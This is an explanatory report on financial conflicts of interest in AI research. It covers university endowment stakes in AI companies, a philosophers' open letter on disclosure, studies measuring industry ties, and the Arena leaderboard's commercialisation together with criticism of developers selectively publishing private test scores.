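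Editors have some reason to leave endowments out of disclosure rules. If every author at a university that invests in an index fund declared its holdings in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, the disclosure would appear on nearly every computer science paper and readers would learn to skip it. A rule limited to large direct stakes would avoid that.

### A Michigan study of an OpenAI model

Suppose a researcher at the University of Michigan publishes a study of whether an OpenAI model helps people plan cyberattacks. The researcher used free credits from OpenAI's partnership with the university, owns no shares in the company and has no federal grant. A careful reader would want to know every financial tie between the university and OpenAI.

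| Where the reader looks | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-interest and funding statements | The OpenAI credits | The university's stake |
| University announcements | OpenAI pays for research at Michigan | Which researchers benefit |
| Monthly report to the regents | $8.4 billion in venture capital | All company names |
| Annual investment report | OpenAI's name, in the year of purchase | The amount |
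| 13F filings | Nothing until OpenAI's shares trade on an exchange | The whole stake |
| Federal tax return | Nothing, as state universities rarely file one | The whole stake |
| University conflict of interest office | The researcher's own interests, if reportable | Usually closed to readers |
| Exhibit in *Musk v. Altman* | $20 million invested, $2 billion target | What the stake is worth now |

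Someone who read only the paper would learn about a few thousand dollars of credits but not about Michigan's stake in OpenAI. From December 2023, a web search would have turned up the investment in *Fortune*, but not its size. The size has been easy to find since May 2026, because it happened to come out in the trial of a lawsuit between other parties. If Michigan had invested through a venture fund, a reader would probably still find nothing.

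The author could fix this with one sentence explaining that the university holds an investment in OpenAI and receives research money from it, and that the author had no part in either decision. No rule stops an author from adding it, but the first person in a department to do so may seem to be accusing the university of something. Michigan could spare its staff this difficulty by publishing a list of its direct stakes in AI companies, which every author could cite.

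### The philosophers' open letter

Philosophy has much weaker disclosure rules than medicine. In the summer of 2026, two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, published an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require authors to declare competing interests. O'Connor told *Science* that the connection between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

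*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gives a broad list of ties to disclose. The financial ones are jobs, consulting, grants and "personal investments in relevant companies". The others include unpaid work, free access to data or models, and close relationships with a company's employees. Access to models is a sensible addition, because a company can withdraw it as easily as a grant. The list does not mention the employer's investments. A philosopher at UC Irvine who followed it exactly could write about Grok without noting that the University of California's investment arm held about $1 billion of SpaceX.

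*Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, by O'Connor and Callender, warned of industrial selection without using the term. For instance, a company can fund research on how social media users spread misinformation but not on the part platforms play. The letter had about 170 signatures when they wrote, and an editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* replied that the journal would consider the proposal before reopening submissions.

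The most developed reply came from the philosopher Victor Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, he accepted the letter's main proposal. He wrote that a reader can check whether an argument is valid, but not which questions the author passed over or whether the author dealt with the strongest objection in a few hurried lines. He thought the letter went too far in asking for disclosure of personal relationships and for declarations on papers already published.

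Kumar disagreed with the letter about where the bias lies. Most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, and he thinks this is partly because journals prefer articles that find problems and funders pay people to look for them. Academics also have reasons to dislike chatbots, which have disrupted their teaching and may lower their status. On this view, a few enthusiasts with industry money make the literature a little less lopsided. Kumar also argued that other funders steer research. His main example was the Mellon Foundation, the dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, which decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants. He disclosed at the end that a grant involving the John Templeton Foundation, another large philanthropy, had supported the essay.

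Callender replied in the comments on the original post that biased work can do great damage even when it is a small minority of the research. Most of the funding for research linking smoking to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, but the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. A handful of scientists greatly increased public doubt about climate change because their articles reached Congress, local commissions and the press.

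The two claims are compatible. Kumar was describing the balance of a whole literature, and Callender was describing what happens when an interested party picks a few items out of it. Which matters more depends on the reader. Another philosopher who follows the debate will see plenty of criticism of AI, but a legislator who has read only three papers supplied by a lobbyist may see none, and would benefit from a line about funding. Kumar replied that social and professional incentives still distort the field more. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement that would settle this, and a disclosure form could not capture such incentives anyway.

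Kumar also feared that disclosure would be a first step towards exclusion. He reasoned that if the signatories really think AI companies resemble tobacco companies, a note at the end of an article will not satisfy them, and journals might refuse papers from people with industry ties. O'Connor and Callender had given him some grounds for this fear by calling disclosure a first step and "likely not the last we'll need". When Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked what would follow, Callender replied that the letter asked only for transparency. He mentioned measures between disclosure and refusal, such as the special review that the University of California requires before anyone accepts tobacco money. Kumar then asked why philosophers should not cut ties altogether if AI was no less harmful than tobacco. Callender did not answer that question in the thread.

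Lin, who also has industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the burden of disclosure and what outsiders might do with the information. He asked whether travel to an AI conference at a sponsor's expense would count, and doubted that he could work out who had paid for all his trips in 20 years. O'Connor thought this burden didn't justify hiding possible attempts by industry to influence the field. Callender pointed out that drug companies once courted doctors with trips to the Bahamas. Another commenter suggested a public register that each author would keep up to date and cite in papers, which would address much of Lin's complaint. A register would also suit universities, because their holdings change too often for old articles to be corrected each time.

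A journal can require an author who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a company to state that the agreement exists, but the author may be unable to describe what it covers.

### How readers and authors respond

Disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't change the incentive behind it. A researcher who hopes for another OpenAI grant will want it just as much after declaring the last one. Disclosure can help only if readers use the information well, or if having to declare a tie makes people less willing to accept it.

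The evidence on how disclosure affects readers is mixed. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, which is presumably the purpose of disclosure, but they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones. If readers of AI research reacted the same way, a careful safety test paid for by Google would lose as much credibility as a careless one.

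Disclosure may not change how expert reviewers rate a paper. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), John and colleagues ran a trial at a medical journal in which only some reviewers received the authors' declarations. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers may have trusted their own reading of the methods, or they may not have known how much to adjust for a conflict. A statement such as "the author has consulted for OpenAI" doesn't help reviewers judge this, because it covers both a $500 talk and a $200,000 contract.

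Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it, sometimes for the worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. They gave inflated advice, and exaggerated more when they had to reveal how they were paid. The guessers allowed for this, but not by enough, and did worse than when the advisers' pay was not disclosed. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Researchers, unlike these advisers, have colleagues who can check their work and reputations that last for decades, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to them.

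A later and more encouraging experiment, Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they would have to disclose it. A professor who would be embarrassed to declare a consulting fee can turn it down, but an author at Michigan cannot sell the university's stake in OpenAI. Disclosure could influence the investment office, but only if the university had to publish the stake.

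Authors have some reason to fear that readers will trust their work less if they disclose a conflict. An editor at ProMarket, a publication on competition and economic policy, said that it requires disclosures but never uses them to ban a writer. The editor also mentioned a study showing that conflicts reduce trust in research, which proposed that universities discount heavily conflicted work when they decide on promotions. That would give disclosures consequences, but it would also give authors a strong reason to leave conflicts out, and few policies explain how anyone would detect the omissions.

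Competing-interest statements also appear only in papers that get written. If a laboratory drops a study of OpenAI's products because it hopes OpenAI will renew its credits, there is no paper in which to disclose the conflict.

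## What studies have measured

Authors often leave company ties out of their papers, so several research teams have looked for them in grant announcements, CVs and acknowledgements. Nobody seems to have published a count of these ties among AI safety researchers. The best measurements come from research on social media, where academics also depend on a few companies for data and money. Some of those companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, also develop AI models.

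### Social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and four related journals. The researchers looked for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, which all own social media platforms. An author had a tie if they had received money from one of the companies, worked for it, or published with one of its employees. A paper counted as tied if any author had a tie within the period the journal asks about, which is three to five years. The researchers found the ties in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, and in the companies' grant announcements. They then confirmed every grant and job from a separate source.

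By this measure, 49 per cent of the papers had a company tie. Only 20 per cent of all the papers disclosed one in the authors' affiliations, the acknowledgements or the competing-interest statement. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent, or about 95, had a company tie.

These figures count a paper if any of its authors had a tie to a social media company, so they are higher than the share of authors with ties, which was 21 per cent. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51 per cent chance of including at least one author with a tie. But the ties were concentrated. The team added up the years in which each author had received money from each company or worked with it, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie.

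The most common tie was a joint paper with a company employee, which counts the same as a grant in the 49 per cent figure. Many researchers would not consider past co-authorship a competing interest, and readers may reasonably care less about it than about a grant.

The team also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34 per cent of them had a tie. The editors with ties handled about a third of the papers, none of which mentioned the editor's tie. Journals expect editors not to handle papers by recent co-authors, but 11 per cent of the papers handled by editors with ties were by people they had recently published with. The team found no such case among editors without ties. Of 82 reviewers who had let a journal print their names, 30 per cent had a tie. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble those who gave their names, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about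 80 per cent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

Editors appear to have more ties than authors, but part of the difference may come from the method. The team read the editors' CVs where it could find them, but relied on public records for the authors. When it compared the two sources, public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which editors had received company money, so the authors' CVs would probably have revealed more ties too.

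Company ties also varied by topic. The team sorted the papers into five groups based on shared references. Three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, had about the expected share of ties. Ties were more common than expected in papers on how people share misinformation, many of which report experiments with false headlines. They were less common than expected in papers on platform dynamics, which the team thinks are more likely to reveal harm from a platform's design. Each group had only 31 to 82 papers, so a modest number of papers could change these results. Researchers who study platform dynamics may also have had fewer ties because they used public data, which they could get without a company's help.

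The study has other limits. Public records miss consulting fees, shares and unconditional gifts, so the true number of ties is probably higher. The team looked only at leading journals, where company-linked papers may be more common because they can offer unusual data. The team has not released its data, which would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot check which ties it counted. One of the four authors, Cailin O'Connor, also co-wrote the open letter that asked philosophy journals to require disclosure. Two others belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft, and they declared this in the paper.

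It is hard to predict whether a similar study of AI safety would find more ties or fewer. Academics can test a public chatbot without its maker's help, while they usually need the owner's cooperation to run an experiment on a social media platform, so there could be fewer ties. But AI research needs expensive computing power, and people often move between universities and AI companies, so there could be more.

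### How much AI research has company money or authors

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured company funding of AI research by searching about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for funders named in the acknowledgements. The share that named a company funder rose from under 1 per cent in 1998 to 4 per cent in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and charities funded about five times as many papers as companies did.

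Their data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they predate OpenAI's NextGenAI grants and most of the current interest in AI safety. The database they used also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies moved some of their work from conferences to their own websites and preprint sites, so the fall after 2020 does not have to mean that companies spent less on research.

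Company-funded papers are cited more often. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that listed no funder. Part of the reason is that companies publish tools that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent and 2 per cent for the other two groups, but this comparison is unreliable because, unlike the medians, it favours small groups. They divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 500 if 500 of its papers have at least 500 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the size of a group, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest, with about 4,800 papers.

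The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers tend to cite one another. Their rate of doing so was two percentage points above the average for all three groups. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers showed an even stronger tendency to cite their own group, so the result is poor evidence that company-funded research is especially insular.

Other teams have counted authors' employers, which are easier to find than their funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that more than a quarter of the papers it collected on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, had at least one author at a company. In 2024, more than a third did. The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require competing-interest statements, so the study could not have counted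 declared funding in the same way. The study treats every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, which is a broad use of the term because a professor who writes with a Google engineer may have no financial interest in Google.

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) identifies papers with authors from both a company and a university. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most such papers are in China, so the results apply less well to the American universities whose endowments have drawn attention.

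| Papers studied | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 295 social media papers in leading journals | Money, a job or a joint paper with a company, for any author | 49% |
| 58,687 language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | An author who works for a company | 28% |
| Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | A company funder in the acknowledgements | 10% |
| 20,549 papers at two AI conferences, 2010–2023 | Authors from both a company and a university | 9% |

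Someone could quote the first row to show that companies dominate technology research, or the third to show the opposite. Much of the gap between the two rows comes from their definitions, because the first counts a grant that an author received two years earlier for other work and the third does not.

Acknowledgements also omit some of the funding they should record. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, but that only 472 papers in OpenAlex by independent academics acknowledged Meta as a funder. This comparison of people with papers is rough, because one grant may lead to several papers or none, and OpenAlex may miss some acknowledgements. The check of editors' CVs is better evidence, because it compares two records of the same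 people's funding. Both comparisons suggest that the 10 per cent in the table is too low.

### Which risks companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to AI safety research, although it counted topics and not financial ties. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A language model made by OpenAI helped sort the papers by title and abstract, and classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

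Safety was the subject of 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing models before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and on bias against particular groups. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to a belief among some researchers that the gravest danger is a future AI that escapes human control. They did not test either explanation.

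They also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas in which products already in use could do harm. These areas accounted for 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. The team divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Each percentage below is the number of papers in an area divided by the total for the universities or the companies.

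| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
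| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their attention than universities did to misinformation and medical settings, but twice as large a share to accuracy. Companies have a commercial reason to work on accuracy, because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts. The two groups differed little in the remaining areas. Universities neglected persuasion and addiction as much as companies did, though these are the subjects a company selling a chatbot might least want investigated. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group about addiction to chatbots or about people forming relationships with them.

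The search was crude. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned clinicians or hospitals, and only 26 per cent of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. The universities' lead in the medical category may therefore reflect interest in medical uses of AI more than concern about their dangers. The search terms for persuasion and addiction did not include "companion" or "loneliness", so the search could have missed relevant papers. The sample also leaves out other universities, such as Arizona State and Loyola Chicago, where Jiang and colleagues did their later work on sycophancy.

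The larger problem for studying the effect of company money is that Strauss and colleagues compared company employees with academics, but not funded academics with unfunded ones. Company money also reaches academics in the sample. IBM, for example, funds a laboratory at MIT. If such funding had drawn academics towards the companies' favourite topics, university papers would look more like company papers, and the effect of the money would be harder to see in this comparison.

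Yamauchi and Katsurai offer some evidence against a strong effect on topics. They used software to compare the content of joint papers by company and university authors with that of all other papers, and found no significant differences. However, they studied AI research in general, much of it on technical methods, where a company has little reason to prefer one conclusion to another. A difference confined to research on harms would be hard to detect in such a sample.

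### The early estimate for AI ethics professors

The most widely quoted figure on AI ethics researchers, and one of the oldest, comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The paper found that 58 per cent of those whose funding could be established had at some point received a grant or award from at least one of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covered computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and counted anyone who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015 as working on the subject. Abdalla and Abdalla took the funding information from the professors' websites and CVs.

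That percentage is 19 of 33 professors. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had taken company money, the true share would be 39 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 71 per cent. The four universities are among the richest and most prominent in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warned that their results may not apply to other universities.

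Of the professors at these universities who worked on any kind of AI and whose funding was known, 48 out of 83 (58 per cent) had received company money, the same percentage as among ethics researchers. For all computer science professors, the figure was 52 per cent. The data therefore give no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers for funding.

A wider definition that included internships, consulting and student fellowships raised the share to 32 out of 33. Mohamed Abdalla had once been an intern at Google, which he declared, so he would have met this definition himself. The higher share is weak evidence about anyone's independence, because the definition treats a student's summer job the same as a current research grant.

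The two also examined opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI. They found 17, of which 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas later cited this result as 59 per cent of papers on ethical and societal questions in "top AI journals", which makes the sample sound much broader than it was.

Some early readers objected that peer review already protected research from its funders. Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine and public health also had peer review, and had not considered it sufficient protection against the influence of industry money. Their reply is persuasive on the choice of topics, because reviewers judge submitted papers and cannot assess research that was never done. It is weaker on technical errors, which reviewers are better placed to catch. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to have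 shown that companies intended to influence anyone, or that any professor's conclusions had changed.

Five years later, only scattered counts of this kind exist for AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that one article on AI regulation had 17 authors, five of whom, including a vice-president at Meta, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Critics had picked out that article because they objected to it, so the proportion can't be generalized to other policy articles.

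### Selection or influence

All these studies count researchers' ties to companies, and some relate the ties to research topics. None can show that company money changed what a researcher found, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say so about their own results. A company may change the priorities of the people it funds, or it may fund people whose priorities it already liked. Fame may also attract company money, which would explain why the most published authors have the most ties.

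Funded researchers may reach more reassuring conclusions than unfunded ones even if the money changed no one's mind, because those who already held reassuring views may be more likely to get funding. Bosten and Kleinberg propose separating this selection from influence by comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. The same approach would work for grants. It would remove fixed differences between people, but researchers whose views are already shifting may be the ones who apply. A better method would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so selection would be unlikely to explain a later difference between them. The funder would have to release its reviewers' scores, and the current AI programmes are small. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, for instance, chose only 11 grantees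 in its latest round, too few for a reliable comparison.

Medicine has stronger evidence because many teams test the same drugs, so researchers can compare the results of funded and unfunded teams. Similar comparisons exist for food. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition studies, which found that those paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Part of such a difference may arise because companies can choose to fund the studies most likely to turn out well. No one appears to have made this comparison for AI, for example by checking whether teams with company funding report fewer problems when they test the same model for the same danger. It would be feasible, since dozens of academic groups test the same few models.

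Even without any pressure on researchers, a choice of method can decide what a paper reports. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared how Meta's researchers and their collaborators had tested for good and bad effects of the platform. Meta's own research on well-being accepted a benefit as real if a result that strong had less than a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance. A later collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election measured many outcomes and used a stricter test. One result was a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The probability of a result that strong arising by chance was 1.5 per cent before correction for multiple tests and 7.6 per cent after it. The team did not count the result as significant, though it would have met the standard used in the well-being research.

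The example shows how much such decisions can matter, but it is not good evidence of bias. Statisticians recommend a correction when a study tests many outcomes, and the two standards came from different projects.

Meta's control of the product caused a more serious problem in the same collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the election, without telling the public, and that these reduced the amount of it during the study. The measures may have been good for users, but they meant that the academics were studying a platform that differed from the usual one, and the journal's reviewers and editors did not know. A developer could likewise change an AI model while a university team was testing it, and no rule on funding or disclosure would reveal the change. Teams can reduce this risk by testing a fixed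 version of the model and recording when they tested it.

### Endowment holdings

No published study appears to link what a university's endowment owns to what its researchers study or find. The evidence so far concerns how endowments affect other parts of a university.

Endowment gains and losses affect academic staff. According to the University of Illinois, research by Weisbenner and Brown found that universities whose endowments did well in a downturn, while their peers suffered losses, hired more tenured and tenure-track faculty the following year. When endowments rise, highly selective universities tend to raise the pay of these faculty, while less selective ones tend to spend more on student aid and lecturers' pay. A professor can therefore benefit personally when the university's investments do well, but the benefit depends on the whole endowment, so the professor has little reason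 to protect any one company in it.

Aragon, Jiang and colleagues found in *Responsible investing* that universities with responsible investment policies went on to receive more student applications and unusually large donations, worth 12 per cent of the endowment's assets in total. These universities may already have differed from others, since those that depended on donations or faced pressure from stakeholders were more likely to adopt a policy. The study covers donors and applicants, and a university could please both without changing anything in its laboratories.

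SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 may offer the best opportunity to study how universities' shareholdings affect their research. Universities that already held SpaceX shares had not bought them out of enthusiasm for AI, which removes one kind of selection. Researchers could collect academic papers that test Grok and other chatbots, and compare those from universities known to have held SpaceX shares with those from similar universities that did not, before and after the merger. If the shares mattered, papers from the first group would become less critical of Grok but not of its competitors.

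Such a study would probably find no effect, whether or not endowments matter. With 50 papers from each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 30 percentage points or more in how often authors reported serious problems, and nobody expects an effect that large. Many of the authors would not have known about the shares until after SpaceX listed in June. The team would also count some universities with large holdings as having none, because stakes held through venture funds can remain secret. These errors would make any real effect look smaller.

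## AI evaluation that comes out of universities

Unlike most papers about AI, a test of a company's product can affect what the company earns. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes customers using scores to judge abilities they cannot check themselves, investors favouring companies with high scores, and regulators relying on public results because they cannot see inside the companies. The paper bases a simulation on these links and does not measure them, but they are plausible, and they give developers a strong interest in how their models score.

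Testers also depend on the companies they test. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer sets the price, decides who can try a model before release, and can close a tester's account. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run them.

### How a Berkeley project became a company

The best-known ranking of AI models began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project run by researchers and students at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site changed its name to LMArena and then, in early 2026, to Arena.

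LMArena's founders announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). LMArena told users that some of the team had recently graduated and wanted to keep working on the site. A project that relies on doctoral students loses its staff when they graduate. LMArena also promised to stay neutral.

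In May 2025 LMArena raised $100 million in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) put the company's value at $600 million. LMArena's announcement quoted Jagdeep Singh Bachher, the university's investment chief, on the importance of supporting innovation from university laboratories. Bachher launched the AI Futures Lab at Berkeley the same week. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, co-founded LMArena.

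That September the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. In January 2026 UC Investments and the venture firm Felicis co-led the company's $150 million second round. The Information reported that the round valued the company at $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. At the time, two Google models and one from xAI held the top three places in the ranking, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Leading developers would probably hold those places whether or not they paid.

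By June 2026 Arena's sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's chief executive acknowledged this income was not recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy one can stop buying.

Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) does not name UC Investments among the investors, but its list is incomplete, and nothing suggests that the university has sold its earlier shares. Arena also released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in everyday use. Arena now sells services to companies whose models it judges on safety as well as popularity.

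### The University of California's interests

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The University of California owns part of Arena | The company announced both investments, but the size of the stake is not public |
| A Berkeley professor co-founded Arena | The company's 2025 announcement |
| Arena ranks models made by its customers | The public ranking and press reports, which do not give the amounts paid |
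| The university has owned part of xAI through SpaceX | A press report of a stake of about $1 billion after the June 2026 listing |
| The university has influenced a ranking | No public evidence |

Both of the university's known investments in the ranking company Arena came before SpaceX merged with xAI, so the investment office did not own part of xAI when it made them.

A rough calculation suggests that the university would gain little from helping Grok. Suppose it owns 5 per cent of Arena, worth $155 million at the October valuation. If AI is about a fifth of SpaceX's value, the university's SpaceX stake includes about $200 million of xAI. A rigged ranking that raised xAI's value by 2 per cent would earn the university $4 million. If the rigging were discovered and Arena lost half its value, the university would lose about $78 million. Even ignoring the damage to its reputation, the university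 would expect to profit only if it thought the chance of discovery was below roughly one in 20.

Arena's dependence on its customers is a more serious conflict. All its shareholders gain when large developers keep buying, so they have some reason to want policies those developers like. Other investors also have interests on both sides, including Khosla Ventures, which co-led the October round and was an early investor in OpenAI alongside the University of Michigan.

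The university's stake may matter more to its own researchers. A Berkeley doctoral student who found a serious fault in Arena's method would be criticising a company that the university partly owns and that a Berkeley professor helped found. The student might publish anyway, but would have more reason to hesitate than a student elsewhere.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena does not rank models simply by how often they win, because a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. Each AI model has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that voters will prefer one model to the other. On Arena's scale, the formula is:

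P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent. Software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, and these scores can compare models that were never matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the method puts A 200 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 76 per cent of their contests.

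The scores are uncertain because the votes are a sample. After about 1,000 votes, a model's score could be off by some 20 points in either direction. The method also assumes that the sample is fair, meaning nobody has kept a model's lucky results and dropped the unlucky ones.

Even a perfectly accurate Arena score measures only which answers voters prefer. A voter who asks a medical question may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. Arena offers a ranking that adjusts for style and formatting, but voters may still lack the expertise to tell which answer is correct.

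### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, the month the company was formed, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the version they chose. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta's public entry then took second place. That entry was an experimental model tuned for conversation, which differed from the Llama 4 model that Meta released for download.

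If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will probably be about 20 points too high. The developer can publish that copy and withdraw the rest, which makes the model look better than it is even though every vote was honest.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by entering the same model twice without telling the site's organisers. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

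The study also found that developers received very different amounts of data from the site. Google's models took part in about 19 per cent of the contests and OpenAI's in about 20 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had about 30 per cent. A company that runs its own model sees all the questions users send it and can train on them. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

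Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is what a good test should do. It estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new users voted. It also objected that the related test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters.

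Arena was right that the study overstated some of the gains. Singh and colleagues give a simulated advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and both figures depend on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Arena was also right that the two identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, but a developer who can choose the best of many scores benefits from that error. Extra votes reduce the problem. If the lucky copy in the example above gets 9,000 more votes, its 20-point advantage falls to about 2.

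A model with an 11-point lead over another would win less than 52 per cent of votes between them, a difference few users would notice. When scores are close, though, 11 points could move a model up several places, and companies advertise their rankings. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison thought that Arena's first response missed the main point, because developers could still hide their weaker results. Arena later promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. It did not promise to publish the scores of versions that developers never released.

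The critics also had a conflict of interest. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, and they disclosed that their experience submitting those models to Arena had prompted the research. The other five included academics at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

None of this shows that the University of California's stake distorted the ranking. The study's data end in April 2025, a month before the company announced the university's investment and five months before it launched its paid service. Singh and colleagues suggested that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large developers. A project that depends on companies to supply models could make such concessions even if it had no shareholders.

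### A university leaderboard without customers

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has remained an academic project. It tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, on fixed sets of problems such as writing software. It reports what each run cost and how often the agent succeeded, and researchers can inspect the records. In 2025 the team spent about $40,000 on more than 21,000 runs, testing nine models on nine sets of problems.

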